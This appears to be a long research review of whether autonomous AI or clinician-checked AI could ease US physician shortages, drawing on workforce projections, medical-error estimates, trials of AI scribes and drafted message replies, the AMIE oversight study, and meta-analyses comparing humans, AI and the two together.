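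Forecasters have a mixed record even on physician supply, which is easier to project than demand. The AAMC Research and Action Institute compared projections made from 2005 onward with the actual number of US physicians in 2020, and only half had given a range that included it. Nobody can check a projected shortage this way, because unmet demand leaves few records. Forecasts have also switched from surplus to shortage. In 1980 a federal advisory committee warned of a surplus of about 145,000 physicians by 2000, but within a few years of 2000 the AAMC was warning of a shortage.

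### People, places and paperwork

HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects a shortage of 70,610 primary care physicians in 2038, when supply would meet 80% of demand. It also projects that the number of full-time primary care physicians per 100,000 people will barely change, from 82.1 in 2023 to 81.9 in 2038. The shortage grows because the population is aging and older people need more care.

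If supply meets 80% of demand, doctors could close the gap by treating 25% more patients each, which means spending 20% less time on each one. In the earlier example, the clinician who checked every case also saved 20% of the time, but only on a single task. At that rate, AI would have to help with everything a doctor does to close the gap. The autonomous system in the example saved 70%, so it would have to take on tasks that fill about 29% of the day. If AI helps with tasks that fill a quarter of the day, it would free 5% of the day with a clinician checking every case and 17.5% without one.

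This supports Kapoor, but other staff could also do some of the work. HRSA projects a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners and 6,660 physician assistants in 2038, which together exceed the shortage of 70,610 physicians. It warns that nobody has good data on how far one profession can replace another. If nurse practitioners and physician assistants can replace doctors for most routine visits, the primary care shortage depends largely on what each profession is allowed to do, and letting nurse practitioners do more is an alternative to letting software do the work.

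AI would help much less in some other specialties. HealthDay's *ACS* (2026) reports a study that used HRSA's model to project a shortfall of about 27,940 surgeons by 2038. Software that reads images or renews prescriptions can't perform surgery. The study also projects that the supply of ophthalmologists will meet only 71.8% of demand, which would worsen the follow-up problem in autonomous eye screening.

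Doctors are also unevenly distributed. In 2023, 7.2% of US counties had no primary care physician, and about 92 million people now live in areas that the government designates as short of primary care. HRSA calculates that 15,628 more physicians would be enough to remove all of these designations, if they went where they were needed. It also notes that people often mistake uneven distribution for a shortage. By 2038, it expects supply to meet 83% of demand in metropolitan areas and 61% elsewhere, so moving doctors would narrow the gap but leave both short.

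US officials cite the rural shortage as a reason for autonomy, but a doctor in Boston can approve an AI's output for a patient in rural Maine, just as doctors already see distant patients by video. This still takes time the doctor could spend on patients in Boston, who are also waiting. Meeting all demand outside metropolitan areas with 61% of the physicians needed would require cutting the time per patient by 39%, about twice what the approval arrangement in the example could save even if it covered the whole day.

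The third problem is paperwork. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) observed 57 US physicians, who spent 27% of their office day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. HRSA counts all professional hours, so a doctor who spends half the week on this work still counts as a full-time physician. Halving it would free about a quarter of the day, more than the 20% needed to close the national gap in primary care. AI can draft notes and letters without making any clinical decision, so autonomy matters least for this part of the shortage. However, the 49% is an upper limit on paperwork, because it includes the clinical work of reading test results and ordering treatment.

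None of these changes would help people who avoid care because of its cost. Dill cites survey data in which 28% of US adults delayed or went without care for that reason in 2023.

### Whether shortages cost lives

Waiting times are the most direct sign of delayed care. Dill used surveys by the staffing company AMN Healthcare to show that the average wait for an appointment in selected specialties fell from 21 days in 2004 to 19 in 2013, then rose to 31 in 2025. A longer wait could come from fewer doctors, more patients or shorter working hours, and the figures don't show which.

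Several studies link the supply of clinicians to deaths. Basu and colleagues, in *Association of Primary Care Physician Supply With Population Mortality in the United States* (2019), compared US counties between 2005 and 2015 and found that having 10 more primary care physicians per 100,000 people was associated with 51.5 more days of life expectancy. Aiken and colleagues, in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (2014), found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days.

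Such correlations are hard to interpret because doctors like to live in prosperous places, where people are healthier anyway, and a hospital that can afford more nurses can usually afford better equipment. Researchers adjust for income and illness, but only as far as they can measure them.

Policy changes provide a better test of whether staffing affects deaths. In 2016, the Australian state of Queensland set a minimum number of nurses per patient in some hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (McHugh and colleagues, 2021) reported that deaths fell in those hospitals but did not fall significantly in comparison hospitals. The Queensland hospitals were not chosen at random either, but the timing makes it more likely that staffing caused the fall in deaths.

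Becker's Hospital Review's *Residency fill rates worsen for primary care* reports that neither mortality nor the number of physicians per head changed significantly in designated US shortage areas between 1970 and 2018. If designation didn't bring in more doctors, the finding is little evidence of how more doctors would have affected mortality.

Having too few clinicians seems likely to cause deaths, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Software wouldn't necessarily prevent as many deaths as extra clinicians would. An extra primary care physician examines people, notices that one of them has lost weight and persuades another to take their tablets. An extra nurse is at the bedside when a patient gets worse. If AI takes over prescription renewals, patients will benefit in the way these studies suggest only if clinicians spend the time it frees on such work.

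### Deaths from medical error

The claim Kapoor repeated, that medical error was the third leading cause of death in the United States, comes from *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, BMJ, 2016). Makary and Daniel used four earlier estimates of how often error kills hospital patients to arrive at a rate of 0.71% of admissions, then applied it to the 35.4 million US hospital admissions of 2013. This gave 251,454 deaths a year, behind only heart disease and cancer.

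One of the four estimates came from Medicare billing records. The other three came from reviews of patients' records that contained only 35 relevant deaths in total. Taken separately, the four sources imply between about 135,000 and 400,000 deaths a year. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017) objected in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that the underlying studies were not designed to estimate national deaths from error. A patient dying of cancer may receive a wrong dose in their last week without the dose causing their death. About 700,000 people a year die in US hospitals, so Makary and Daniel's figure would mean error causes more than a third of these deaths.

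Estimates are much lower when doctors review the records of patients who died and judge whether better care would have prevented each death. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin et al., 2020) combined eight studies of this kind and found that 3.1% of hospital deaths were preventable, or about 22,000 a year in the United States. Reviewers often disagree about individual cases and may be lenient toward their own profession. They also see only the written record, so they will miss some conditions that nobody diagnosed.

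*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled because of diagnostic error, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of them die. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, the study multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those patients who suffer serious harm as a result. It then extrapolated to other diseases. The estimate covers clinics as well as hospitals, which partly explains how it can exceed Makary and Daniel's total for errors of every kind. It also depends on error rates from many separate studies, ranging from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses.

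The three estimates measure different things, and the highest is about 17 times the lowest. If AI halved deaths from medical error, as Kapoor imagined, it would save about 11,000 lives a year by Rodwin and colleagues' estimate and about 126,000 by Makary and Daniel's. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, who expects autonomous AI to outperform doctors, said of misdiagnosis, "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high." He wants more data so that researchers have a baseline to compare AI with.

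A hospital deciding whether software should renew lisinopril by itself needs to know how often its own prescribers renew it wrongly. Even a precise national total wouldn't provide that rate. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer account for well over a third of the serious harm. Many of these patients are acutely ill and have confusing symptoms, whereas most proposals for autonomy start with routine decisions about stable patients. Automating routine decisions could reduce this harm only indirectly, by giving doctors more time for difficult diagnoses.

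Estimates of error also omit most harm from care that never happened, because a review of records would find no error by a doctor who never saw the patient. At a workshop held by PHTI, a US institute that evaluates health technology, participants wanted developers to compare autonomous AI with the care that patients get today, which for some is none. According to the institute's report, about 120 million US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four of them has it under control.

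### The radiology forecast

Radiology can be used to check an old prediction that AI would make clinicians unnecessary. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and ten years have now passed.

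Radiologists are still in demand. HRSA counted 39,980 active radiologists in the United States in 2023. US training programs offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology positions in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses AI heavily, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Steve Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* in the New York Times. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 workforce census found 29% fewer radiologists than the health service needed, and the College expected the shortfall to reach 39% by 2029.

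One reason is that radiologists do more than read images. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, timed radiologists at Canadian hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their working time interpreting images and the rest on procedures, advising other doctors, teaching and supervising scans. If software did all the interpretation, with no checking, the same radiologists could handle a little over 50% more work, which growing demand for scans could absorb.

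The forecast's failure is weak evidence against autonomy, though, because hospitals hardly tried letting AI read scans alone. Radiologists went on reading nearly every scan themselves, with or without AI. A shortage would have persisted if checking its output used up the time AI saved, as Kapoor argues. The same would be true if the software could do too little of the work, or if cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order more.

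The episode does show the risk of planning staff numbers around expected automation. A US radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2017, they would have had no newly qualified radiologists from 2022. The AAMC Research and Action Institute says policymakers have responded to forecasts of a shortage partly by relying on technology to solve it.

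## Trials of AI that a clinician must check: time, workload and burnout

In 2024, Kapoor doubted that AI with a clinician in the loop would relieve burnout. Hospitals have since tried many AI tools that a clinician must check. Computer logs record how many minutes clinicians spend on notes and messages, and questionnaires measure how exhausted or overloaded they feel. The two measures often give different results, and only saved minutes can ease the clinician shortage.

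### Scribes that draft the visit note

An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Many of the early results came from surveys of clinicians before and after they started using one. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, including a survey of 1,430 clinicians in which burnout fell by 21.2 percentage points in 42 days. Neither of these surveys had a control group. Clinicians may sign up when work is at its worst and feel better a month later even without the scribe, and those who dislike it have less reason to answer the second survey.

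Randomized trials are more informative. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 outpatient physicians were randomly assigned to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to no scribe. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin in which 66 practitioners were randomly assigned to start using a scribe in one of three waves. Those still waiting served as the control group. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke used two scribes in turn. This design can show which scribe works better, but not how either compares with having none.

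The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), wasn't randomized. It tracked 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centers, 1,809 of whom received a scribe, and compared how working time changed in each group. This removes fixed differences between the groups, but not, for example, the effect of a clinician adopting a scribe just as their workload changes.

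| Study | Compared with | Measured time | Reported burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX Copilot | No scribe | Time in notes 1.7% lower, not significant | Exhaustion 0.32 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | No scribe | Time in notes 9.5% lower | Exhaustion 0.23 points lower, just short of significance |
| Afshar and Baumann | Clinicians still waiting | About 20 fewer minutes in notes per 8-hour day | High exhaustion down from 56.1% to 35.4% of clinicians |
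| Chowdhury and colleagues | The other scribe | One scribe saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other | Personal and work burnout lower with both, but no control group |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | No scribe, not randomized | 16 fewer minutes on notes per 8 hours of scheduled patient time | Not measured |

The physicians with DAX Copilot spent about as long on their notes as those with no scribe, but reported less exhaustion. Saved time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that scribes make clinicians feel better. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from memory, even when it takes as long. Ten Wisconsin participants interviewed after the trial described a lower mental load and more attention to the patient.

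Another explanation is that physicians answered the questionnaire more positively because they knew they had a new tool. A trial cannot blind doctors to whether a scribe is writing their notes, and the Wisconsin trial accepted only people willing to use one. However, enthusiasm for a new tool should fade, and the effect in Wisconsin did not detectably change over the 24 weeks.

The improvement in burnout is modest. In the Wisconsin trial, the average burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The fall in the share of clinicians with high exhaustion looks larger, probably because many of them started just above the cutoff.

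Scribes did little to reduce work outside scheduled hours. Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change. In Wisconsin, the apparent reduction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, which they attributed to data artifacts.

These averages include visits in which clinicians didn't use the scribes. Physicians assigned to Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole 9.5% saving came from those visits, their notes took about a third less time. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* found a similar saving in a small test on orthopedic notes, where a physician took 55 seconds to edit an AI draft and 81 seconds to write a note from scratch. Checking a note therefore seems quicker than writing one, though by less than some vendors might hope. For comparison, a human scribe program at two emergency departments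 cut documentation time by 36%, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

Gong and colleagues combined three studies of how common burnout was and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved with a scribe. All three were before-and-after studies without control groups, and combining them doesn't fix that. The range they calculated for the result expected at a new site ran from a 94% reduction in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for scribes reducing burnout and moderate for scribes reducing mental workload.

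### Drafted replies to patients

*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing AI drafts. Sixteen found that AI saved time, and the exception was a study of replies to patients' messages. The pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished.

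Messages sent through patient portals rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Hospitals responded by connecting language models to clinicians' inboxes, so a draft reply is usually ready when a clinician opens a message. The clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply.

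*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians at the University of California San Diego who received AI-drafted replies, half of them three weeks later than the rest, with 70 colleagues who received none. Time spent reading rose by 21.8%, presumably because physicians had both the message and the draft to read. Time spent replying did not change significantly, and replies grew 17.9% longer. Some physicians still liked using the drafts, which helped them sound compassionate. Longer, kinder replies may be better for patients, but they don't free clinician time.

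Garcia and colleagues studied 162 clinicians at Stanford who received AI-drafted replies to messages for five weeks. Clinicians used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one, and the time they spent on messages did not change significantly. But among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 and the average exhaustion score fell by 0.33 points.

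That improvement in exhaustion is about the same as DAX Copilot produced at UCLA on the same scale, though clinicians ignored the drafts four times out of five. The drafts alone probably did not cause it. The study had no control group and compared early summer with late summer, so holidays or general optimism about AI might account for some of the improvement. The result is also a reason to be careful with the before-and-after studies of scribes.

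Newer studies found somewhat better drafts but little more free time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York. Changing the model's instructions raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but adds that time spent reviewing drafts often offset the gain. If a clinician saves 24 seconds by using one draft in five, spending 6 seconds looking at each of the other four cancels the saving. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

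In a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians used the AI draft for 58% of replies, far more than in the American studies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that they wrote faster when they kept much of the draft but took longer to start, so the total time was similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports inconsistent time savings in live use, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

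Better models might help, but some editing has little to do with errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The AI's drafts were generally accurate, and the doctors spent much of their editing adapting generic answers to local practice and local patients' expectations. They got precise results when they edited the text themselves. Telling the AI what to change was less work but led to errors.

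Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply looks like. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. It used past messages because the hospital network does not allow the models to answer live ones. The best models cut the estimated editing by 25 to 26%, according to JUCM, an urgent care medicine journal. The study concluded that developers must adapt models to individual clinicians.

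### The accountability paradox

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking as easy as possible. Their software gathers a patient's drug list, home readings and recent conversations, then drafts a report for the patient on what happened, why it matters and what to do next. The physician sees each passage beside the chart that supports it, edits the text on the same page and approves it.

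Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports. They changed about 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety concern. On average, they rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as a report they would write themselves. But they did not perceive that they had saved significant time. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, in which physicians must verify everything even when the AI is accurate, because they remain responsible for it.

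Nobody timed the reviews in the pilot. The finding that review took about as long as writing comes from the physicians' ratings of "time effort saved", which averaged 4.79, where 5 again meant the same as usual. The three physicians' individual averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. The paper says that writing a report by hand takes at least 15 minutes, but gives no equivalent figure for reviewing one.

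The pilot also didn't test whether accountability causes physicians to verify everything. To show that it does, researchers would need to vary how much responsibility physicians carry and see whether those with less responsibility check less. The three physicians in the pilot might have read every word for other reasons. The model was small and scored lowest on recommending interventions, which matter most to the patient, and 14 of the 24 cases were urgent. A careful doctor would read such drafts closely even if somebody else were liable.

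Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems let physicians verify selectively, for example by concentrating on passages where the software has low confidence. They also think AI may be more useful for deciding which patients need attention first than for speeding up each report. Both would reduce how much a clinician reads, so they move some way toward putting the clinician on the loop.

### Images and alerts

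Gong and colleagues found more mixed results for AI that helps with diagnosis than for scribes, and rated the evidence as very low in certainty. In a German hospital, radiologists reading prostate MRI scans took 23.1 minutes per case with AI and 15.7 minutes without it. Their reported workload did not change significantly. A radiologist who uses such a tool still has to read the scan and then consider every mark the software has made. Diagnostic performance improved, so the extra time may have been worthwhile, but it would make a shortage of radiologists worse.

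Two smaller studies of radiology trainees reported favorable workload ratings, but one gave no figures and the other used a nonstandard scale. None of the three imaging studies measured burnout. Surveys that compare burnout among radiologists who do and don't use AI can't easily show whether AI reduces it. The most overworked departments have the most reason to buy AI, so its users could be more burned out even if it helped them. Surveys could also overstate AI's benefit if well-funded departments buy more software and employ more radiologists.

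An alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised the workload score in a pediatric emergency department from 43 to 57. But in simulated cases, one tool that guided pediatricians through decisions nearly halved their mental effort, and another made it easier for staff to manage massive blood transfusions. The latter two tools helped with decisions clinicians already had to make, whereas an alert can interrupt other work.

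### AI that takes the history

With most of these tools, the clinician sees the patient and the AI adds a draft or a second opinion. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a study Google published in July 2025, divides the work differently. It adapts AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients by text chat, into a version called guardrailed AMIE. This version asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give the patient any individual advice, and a second AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. The system then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews and edits the note and message, and decides whether to send the message or see the patient.

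Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE doing the interview, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers worked under the same ban on giving advice. The overseeing physicians did not know who had done the interview.

AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% for the physicians and 51.7% for the other group. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other group. Independent physicians also rated the overall quality of AMIE's reviewed cases higher. The comparison is unfair to the human clinicians, who were working by text under unfamiliar rules, and the paper says it probably underestimates them.

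Reviewing AMIE's cases took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The full consultations came from an earlier study, so this comparison was not randomized. Typing to a patient is also slow, so review may save less time for doctors who talk to patients in person. Within the trial, physicians took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than those prepared by people, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

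The reviewing physicians' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. Independent experts judged the final decision favorably in only half of AMIE's cases, and most often faulted the reviewer for failing to edit the notes appropriately. The time saving came from a review that did little for diagnostic accuracy. A more thorough review might help more, but it would probably take longer.

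### Why the results differ

The time a clinician saves depends partly on what they already know when they start checking. A doctor who has just spent 15 minutes with a patient can compare the scribe's note with a fresh memory of the visit. A clinician answering a patient's message has to read it, and perhaps look through the record, before they can tell whether the draft is right, and by then they have done much of the work of writing a reply. A radiologist has to repeat even more of the work, because checking a reading of a scan requires reading the scan.

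AMIE seems to break this pattern, because the reviewing physician never met the patient and still saved time. But AMIE had already collected the history, the slowest part of the consultation, and the physician could read it in a few minutes. In Swedish breast screening, AI similarly reduced radiologists' reading workload by helping decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Liability matters too, but probably less than the accountability paradox implies. Responsibility gives clinicians a reason to check, but how long a proper check takes depends largely on the task. Clinicians are also responsible for the notes that AI scribes draft. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, describes reviewing and legally signing drafts as a new responsibility, yet staff there finished their notes hours earlier. The physicians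 who reviewed AMIE's cases had instructions to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome, though they knew no patient could be harmed.

Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians with an AI scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saw about one more a week. In primary care, clinicians saved 25 minutes of total record time per 8 scheduled hours, but the increase in visits was too small to distinguish from zero. None of the five institutions required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Time on notes fell by more than total record time, so some of the time saved on notes went into other work on the record.

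In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, the study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says these time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout that others have reported. That is consistent with the UCLA trial. A hospital might therefore be able to fill the saved minutes with patients and still keep some of the reduction in burnout, but these trials didn't test that. If burnout falls because clinicians have a little slack in the day, extra patients would use up that slack.

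Hospitals can also benefit by saving money. Afshar and Baumann report that the Wisconsin health system cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million. The AI probably saved the clinicians who stopped using scribes much less time than it would save a doctor who had been typing alone, because the scribes were already drafting their notes.

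### How far Kapoor's claim holds

Kapoor's doubt about burnout looks wrong for documentation. In both randomized trials that compared an AI scribe with no scribe, clinicians reported less exhaustion with the scribe, even though they had to check every note. The effect was fairly small, participants knew whether they had a scribe, and the trials lasted only months, but this is still better evidence than anyone had when Kapoor spoke.

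His argument about the shortage is stronger. Closing the projected gap in US primary care would require each doctor to treat about 25% more patients, but the scribes in the largest study were associated with 1.7% more visits. Wider use might double that increase. AMIE's 40% saving is more promising, but if it applied only to the 27% of the day that US doctors spend face to face with patients, it would free about 11% of their time, or roughly half of what the gap requires. That would require AI to take the history in every visit, including those where the doctor needs to examine the patient.

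How much of the original task the checker has to repeat is a better predictor of whether AI eases work than the split between documentation and decisions. Message drafts are a form of documentation and save little or no time, while some decision tools made simulated work easier, so Kapoor is not simply wrong about documentation and right about decisions. For example, once software has put the test results for a lisinopril renewal on one screen, a doctor who approves the renewal properly still has to judge them, which is nearly all that is left of the task.

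## Experiments comparing AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together

Having a clinician approve an AI's output takes time, and it can make the output worse if the clinician replaces more correct answers than wrong ones. In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than humans and AI working together. They conclude that a clinician placed in or on the loop to correct the AI's errors would then probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

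epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports the view that generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. This view excludes physical procedures such as surgery, and also radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

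The essay began as a disagreement with Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. In his book *A Giant Leap*, Wachter predicts that doctors using AI will provide the best care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class." According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel spent years dismissing Vinod Khosla's forecast that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, but changed his mind after reading Wachter's manuscript and then the research.

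Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies comparing AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together, all published since January 2024. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judging the transcripts preferred Google's AMIE to human doctors for taking a history. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

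Two of the four authors have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing them. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome unconflicted rebuttals to all of them. The conflict is a good reason to check the evidence, some of which also comes from companies selling AI, but the claim that humans make AI worse rests mainly on university-led research.

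### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to two groups in late 2023. One group could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual search engines and medical references, while the other had only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for the final diagnosis and for the next steps.

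Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial ruled out a benefit of more than about 8 percentage points. When GPT-4 worked on the same cases without a physician, its median score over three runs was 92%.

This result supports Emanuel and colleagues, who cite it, less strongly than it first appears, because the two scores came from different ways of using the model. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. The physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. The scoring may also have favored the AI, because a model will list every finding for and against three diagnoses, while a doctor with six cases to finish in an hour may leave out what seems obvious.

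The trial also didn't test an approval step. The physicians started with the case and decided what, if anything, to ask the chatbot, whereas a clinician in the loop starts with the AI's finished answer and must act to change it. The trial therefore shows that access to a good model doesn't make doctors as good as the model, but not that a reviewer would have lowered GPT-4's score from 92% to 76%. Google's test of physicians overseeing AMIE came closer to testing the effect of review, and the physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

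Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the investigators suggested poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as explanations, but tested none of them. The same model did help in a second trial by an overlapping group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Physicians may find it easier to take advice on what to do next than to give up a diagnosis they have already made.

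Goh and colleagues warned against taking their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarized the cases in advance. Two of them, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, have since argued for clinician accountability on different grounds, as reported in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but think a clinician must remain accountable for treatment because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. More accurate AI would not resolve this objection. Their argument leaves open whether an accountable clinician must approve each decision or could instead answer for a system they supervise.

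### When people help and when they get in the way

The general claim in the JAMA essay comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed the same task. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers expressed the gaps in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results typically vary.

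On average, the combination beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. It beat humans by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments in the collection, people used similarly accurate AI tools for two tasks, with the same screen layout and participant pool. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, a clinician is worth having in the loop only for tasks where they judge better than the AI, and a hospital needs to compare the two on each task.

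Comparing the combination with the better of two scores is slightly unfair, because the better score may partly reflect luck. This can't fully explain the result, because it would also have counted against the combinations in which humans outperformed the AI. A bigger problem is that results varied greatly between experiments. About a fifth were in medicine, and many of the others used students or people recruited online. An average across tasks involving birds, hotel reviews and X-rays is a poor guide to prescription renewals at a particular hospital.

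In more than 95% of the cases the meta-analysis covered, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the evidence applies mainly to designs that resemble having a clinician in the loop. A clinician on the loop instead samples finished cases and reports patterns of errors to the developer. Emanuel and colleagues go beyond the meta-analysis when they extend its conclusion to that role.

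The experiments in the 2024 paper mostly used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has held for newer ones. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone report a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. Humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. Fewer than a tenth of the results included a measurement of AI working alone. This is a serious gap, because without that measurement, a study that shows AI helps clinicians can't show whether the clinicians improve on the AI's results.

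In the newer analysis, combinations also did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the proposals for delegated autonomy, but it is only a correlation, and the 2024 paper had found just three experiments in which the researchers divided the work in advance.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists, on average, rely too little on AI. People who worry about clinician review are usually concerned about the opposite problem, automation bias, in which clinicians rely on AI too much.

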